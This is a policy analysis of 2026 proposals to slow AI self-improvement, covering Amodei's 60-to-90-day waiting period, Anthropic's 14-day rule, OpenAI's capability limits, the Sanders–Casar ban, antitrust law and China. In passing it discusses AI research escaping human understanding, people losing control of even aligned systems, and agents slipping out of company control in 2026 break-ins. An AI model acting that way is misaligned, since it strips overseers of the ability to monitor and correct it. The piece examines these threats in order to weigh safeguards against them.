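Amodei wants the law to require a company that finishes a model much more capable than its predecessors to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Safety work would be exempt, and the company could presumably keep using its older models for any research.

Suppose a rule makes a company wait W days before using a new model that makes research s times as fast as the previous one did. In those W days, the company uses the previous model to do work that would have taken only W/s days with the new one, so the rule delays the next model by W(1 − 1/s) days.

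| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.8 times as fast | 6 days | 27 days | 40 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait delays research very little while new models contribute little to it, but by almost the full length of the wait if they come to do nearly all of it. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which is fair because it slows the process most when the process is running fastest. If every generation needed the help of the one before, a 90-day wait would also limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait to about 26.

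That limit fails if an older model, which can still be used during the wait, is able to build the next generation without the newest one. A company could also divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which made a model "much more capable". The law would have to apply the threshold to their combined effect.

The wait would also give people time to study each model before it helped build another. METR needed 11 weeks to assess Anthropic's pace, so an investigation of that length would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

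### Anthropic's 14 days and its training delay

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule for any newly trained model that advances the frontier. *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters story published by Global News, says this is much shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and presents the difference as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. If new models make research 1.8 times as fast, the rule sets Anthropic back about six days per generation.

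Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. According to Global News, the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

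According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a company's three-month lead.

Outsiders have little way to confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin, and that the company decides which work counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule. It also found that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of "more than a month" in a filing of 26 October, five weeks before the essay presented it to the public. The filing makes the delay more believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But it suggests that Anthropic had decided on the delay well before it proposed the law, so the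 delay is weak evidence of what the company would give up for the new principles. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the delay had not yet had much effect that customers could notice.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want the laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

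According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, meaning one that does what its developers intend, if it were far beyond human understanding. Better safety research would therefore not remove every reason for a limit. They say society should decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

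To decide when a model has reached a limit, OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. A company can calculate it during training with little extra computation, but two companies' figures can be compared only if both test their models on the same text, divided in the same way. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what a model can do as an agent. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused after the break-in, can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting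 text. Like computing power, perplexity is probably more useful for deciding which models need closer testing than for deciding which are dangerous.

The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do, which OpenAI says has become harder as models improve. As Constantin points out, the proposal does not say where that limit should be, who would check that laboratories complied, or what would happen to any that did not. Until someone settles these details, a company can endorse the proposal without changing its plans. Altman himself called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

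### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing AI development is not enough. In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders compared it to a car racing towards a cliff, whose driver should "hit the brakes" rather than ease off the accelerator. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had adopted safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the law could face dissolution. Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

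The ban's scope depends on how superintelligence is defined. The press release describes it as AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a broader definition from a summary of the bill, which includes systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could plausibly find that some existing models already meet the broader definition. The ban would then apply to products already in use, and the department would have to supervise their destruction.

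The pause would end when the department was working and had issued its rules, regardless of what anyone had learned about the danger. The American pause on funding for pathogen research similarly ended once officials had a review procedure. The administration running the department could end the pause quickly by adopting weak rules, or prolong it by taking years to write strong ones.

Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses but have not agreed on a bill. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

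### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who decides | What ends it | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Progress that outruns safety work; training would continue | Perhaps a year or two of extra time | Companies and democratic governments | Enough progress on safety | Embedded evaluators |
| Amodei, November: waiting period | Use of a much more capable model to build later ones | 60 to 90 days for each model | Congress, with an agency able to extend | The date, unless the agency extends it | Evaluators and compulsory audits |
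| Amodei, November: capability thresholds | Training or deployment of models past a threshold | No fixed time | An agency | Matching improvements in safety | Evaluators and compulsory audits |
| Anthropic's rule | The same use of its own new models | 14 days for each model | Anthropic | The date | Mainly Anthropic's own account |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Its own satisfaction with safety and security | Its own account and its filing to investors |
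| Altman and Brockman | Progress past each agreed limit | No fixed time | Laboratories, and in the end society | Proof of adequate safeguards | Perplexity and other tests, with no named checker |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Development of the most advanced AI | Until rules exist | Congress, then a new department | Rules and a review process | Federal monitoring at every stage |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence | Permanently | Congress | Only another law | Federal monitoring at every stage |

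Of these proposals, only the bill and Amodei's proposed law could bind a company against its will. In the two-laboratory game, the sceptical laboratory continued regardless of what its rival did. A company in that position could ignore all the voluntary measures.

### Whether the danger has to be proved first

The most direct argument for waiting is that nobody has seen AI research run out of control. Amodei concedes that AI cannot yet build its own successor and says only that it may be able to soon. The break-ins of 2026 showed that companies can lose control of agents, which is a different failure from research accelerating beyond human understanding. Someone could reasonably want stronger evidence of runaway research before Congress legislates against it.

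This is a good argument against the Sanders–Casar pause, which would impose its full burden at once, even if recursive self-improvement were decades away. It is much weaker against the waiting period. If AI contributes little to research, the wait would delay a company by only days per generation, and if AI contributes a great deal, the wait would take effect just as the danger becomes more plausible. A sceptic could still object to the cost of the audits and evaluators, or doubt that an agency would be sparing in using its power to extend the wait.

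Trump has expressed some doubt about the danger. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.) Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has also said whoever wins AI wins. More evidence of danger might change his mind about the danger, but it would do little to change this view, which is about rivalry.

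### Rival laboratories and antitrust law

Anthropic's restraint does not bind its competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that a Google manager had spoken in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". A company that accepts the danger can therefore still argue that slowing down alone would only let a competitor take its place. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Waiting longer for evidence would not resolve these concerns about rivalry and trust.

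Antitrust law makes it hard for the laboratories to adopt the obvious remedy, which is to slow down together. American law forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by the leading companies to hold back better products could look like such an agreement. Amodei therefore said in September that joint limits would need an exemption from the US government.

Altman replied two days later that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to start earning one another's trust, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). He wanted each laboratory to do what it could by itself, and thought government help would be necessary mainly for international coordination. The two men disagree less than it seems, because a company can admit evaluators, publish its test results or delay its own model without a competitor's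 agreement, but setting a common speed requires a joint decision. OpenAI evidently saw the legal risk in such a decision, since Infobae, citing Wired, reports that the company had asked legislators whether a coordinated pause would break the law.

Antitrust law thus makes it harder for companies to agree on a joint suspension, but it does not justify a company's failure to act on its own. Congress could pass a narrow exemption for agreements on safety limits that excluded agreements on prices and customers. It could also impose the same suspension on every frontier company, so that the companies would not need an agreement. Either course requires legislators who think the danger is serious enough to act on, so Congress would also face the debate over whether to "wait and see".

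### China

Even a law that covered every American laboratory would not apply to Chinese ones. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation of American models by 40 days and Chinese developers lost no time, a six-month lead would last four to five generations. Chinese companies would probably lose some time too, because developers who follow the leaders learn from their models. The United States therefore seems able to sustain the waiting period for a year or two, but sustaining it indefinitely would be harder unless China adopts something similar.

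Amodei wants to slow China through tighter controls on chip exports and limits on its remote use of foreign data centres. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to go slowly. He also suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement that both sides would accept, like the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles, and judged it just at the edge of what is possible. Compliance would be harder to verify than under SALT, because satellites could count missile silos but nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is running a forbidden kind of research.

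Export controls make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they also make it harder to persuade Beijing that a joint limit is about safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September essay an attempt to hold back China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quotes it.

In September the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two sides' published accounts, which differ mainly in that China calls the subject AI. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the countries to exchange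 methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement recorded this agreement.

None of these steps limits research. The incident channel could still help the two governments agree to a later suspension, because a government that hears promptly about the other's accidents has more reason to believe that both face the same danger. However, the channel could not show either government that the other had stopped its research.

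### Distrust of the companies and of the regulator

Other critics doubt the proposers' motives. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that a law aimed only at laboratories with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's outline exempts smaller companies, which partly addresses this complaint, but a start-up would come under the law as soon as it approached the frontier. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported slowing down provided a handful of organisations could not control the mechanism.

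Le Pogam's other objection is stronger. He says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The June 2026 export ban gives this worry some support, since Anthropic says officials gave no detailed written reason for it. A law could reduce the risk by requiring the agency to publish its reasons, limiting how often it could extend a wait, and letting companies appeal to a court.

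These objections are about trust. Some people who raise them would be just as suspicious if the danger were certain, because an emergency makes it easier to pass a rule that favours the people who wrote it. The objections are reasons to draft the law carefully and to stop the companies from judging their own compliance, but not to wait, because delay is unlikely to weaken the companies' influence.

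The same distrust applies to the evaluators on whom Amodei's plan relies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says the companies have not given them the full access an employee has, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. To check that a company was observing a waiting period, an evaluator would need to see records of which models were doing which work. If the company could withhold those records as commercially sensitive, it would in practice be checking its own compliance.

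### Whether slowing down is enough

Mowshowitz also thinks the plan as a whole is too weak. He agrees with most of Amodei's principles but thinks they would do little to stop a company determined to get around them. A company could, for example, write a risk report that satisfied the law but gave the regulator very little information. He complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes people can build advanced AI safely, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it.

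Some opponents of a pause object only to stopping alone. They would accept a pause that included China, and verification could in principle satisfy them. Others would still refuse because they think the benefits are worth the remaining risk, or that the risk is small. Amodei has given both kinds of reason, so it is hard to tell what agreement, if any, would change his mind.

Supporters of a ban disagree with Amodei more about safety than about speed. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, said that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. If he is right, waiting 90 days per model mostly postpones the catastrophe, unless researchers use the time to find a method of control they now lack. If Amodei is right that careful work can make the risk very small, a permanent ban would give up enormous benefits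 to avoid a danger that could have been managed by slowing down. The waiting period would provide some evidence on this, because researchers would have two or three months to find out whether they could still understand and control each new model. Amodei's outline lets the agency extend the wait if they cannot, but it doesn't specify any result that would require an extension.
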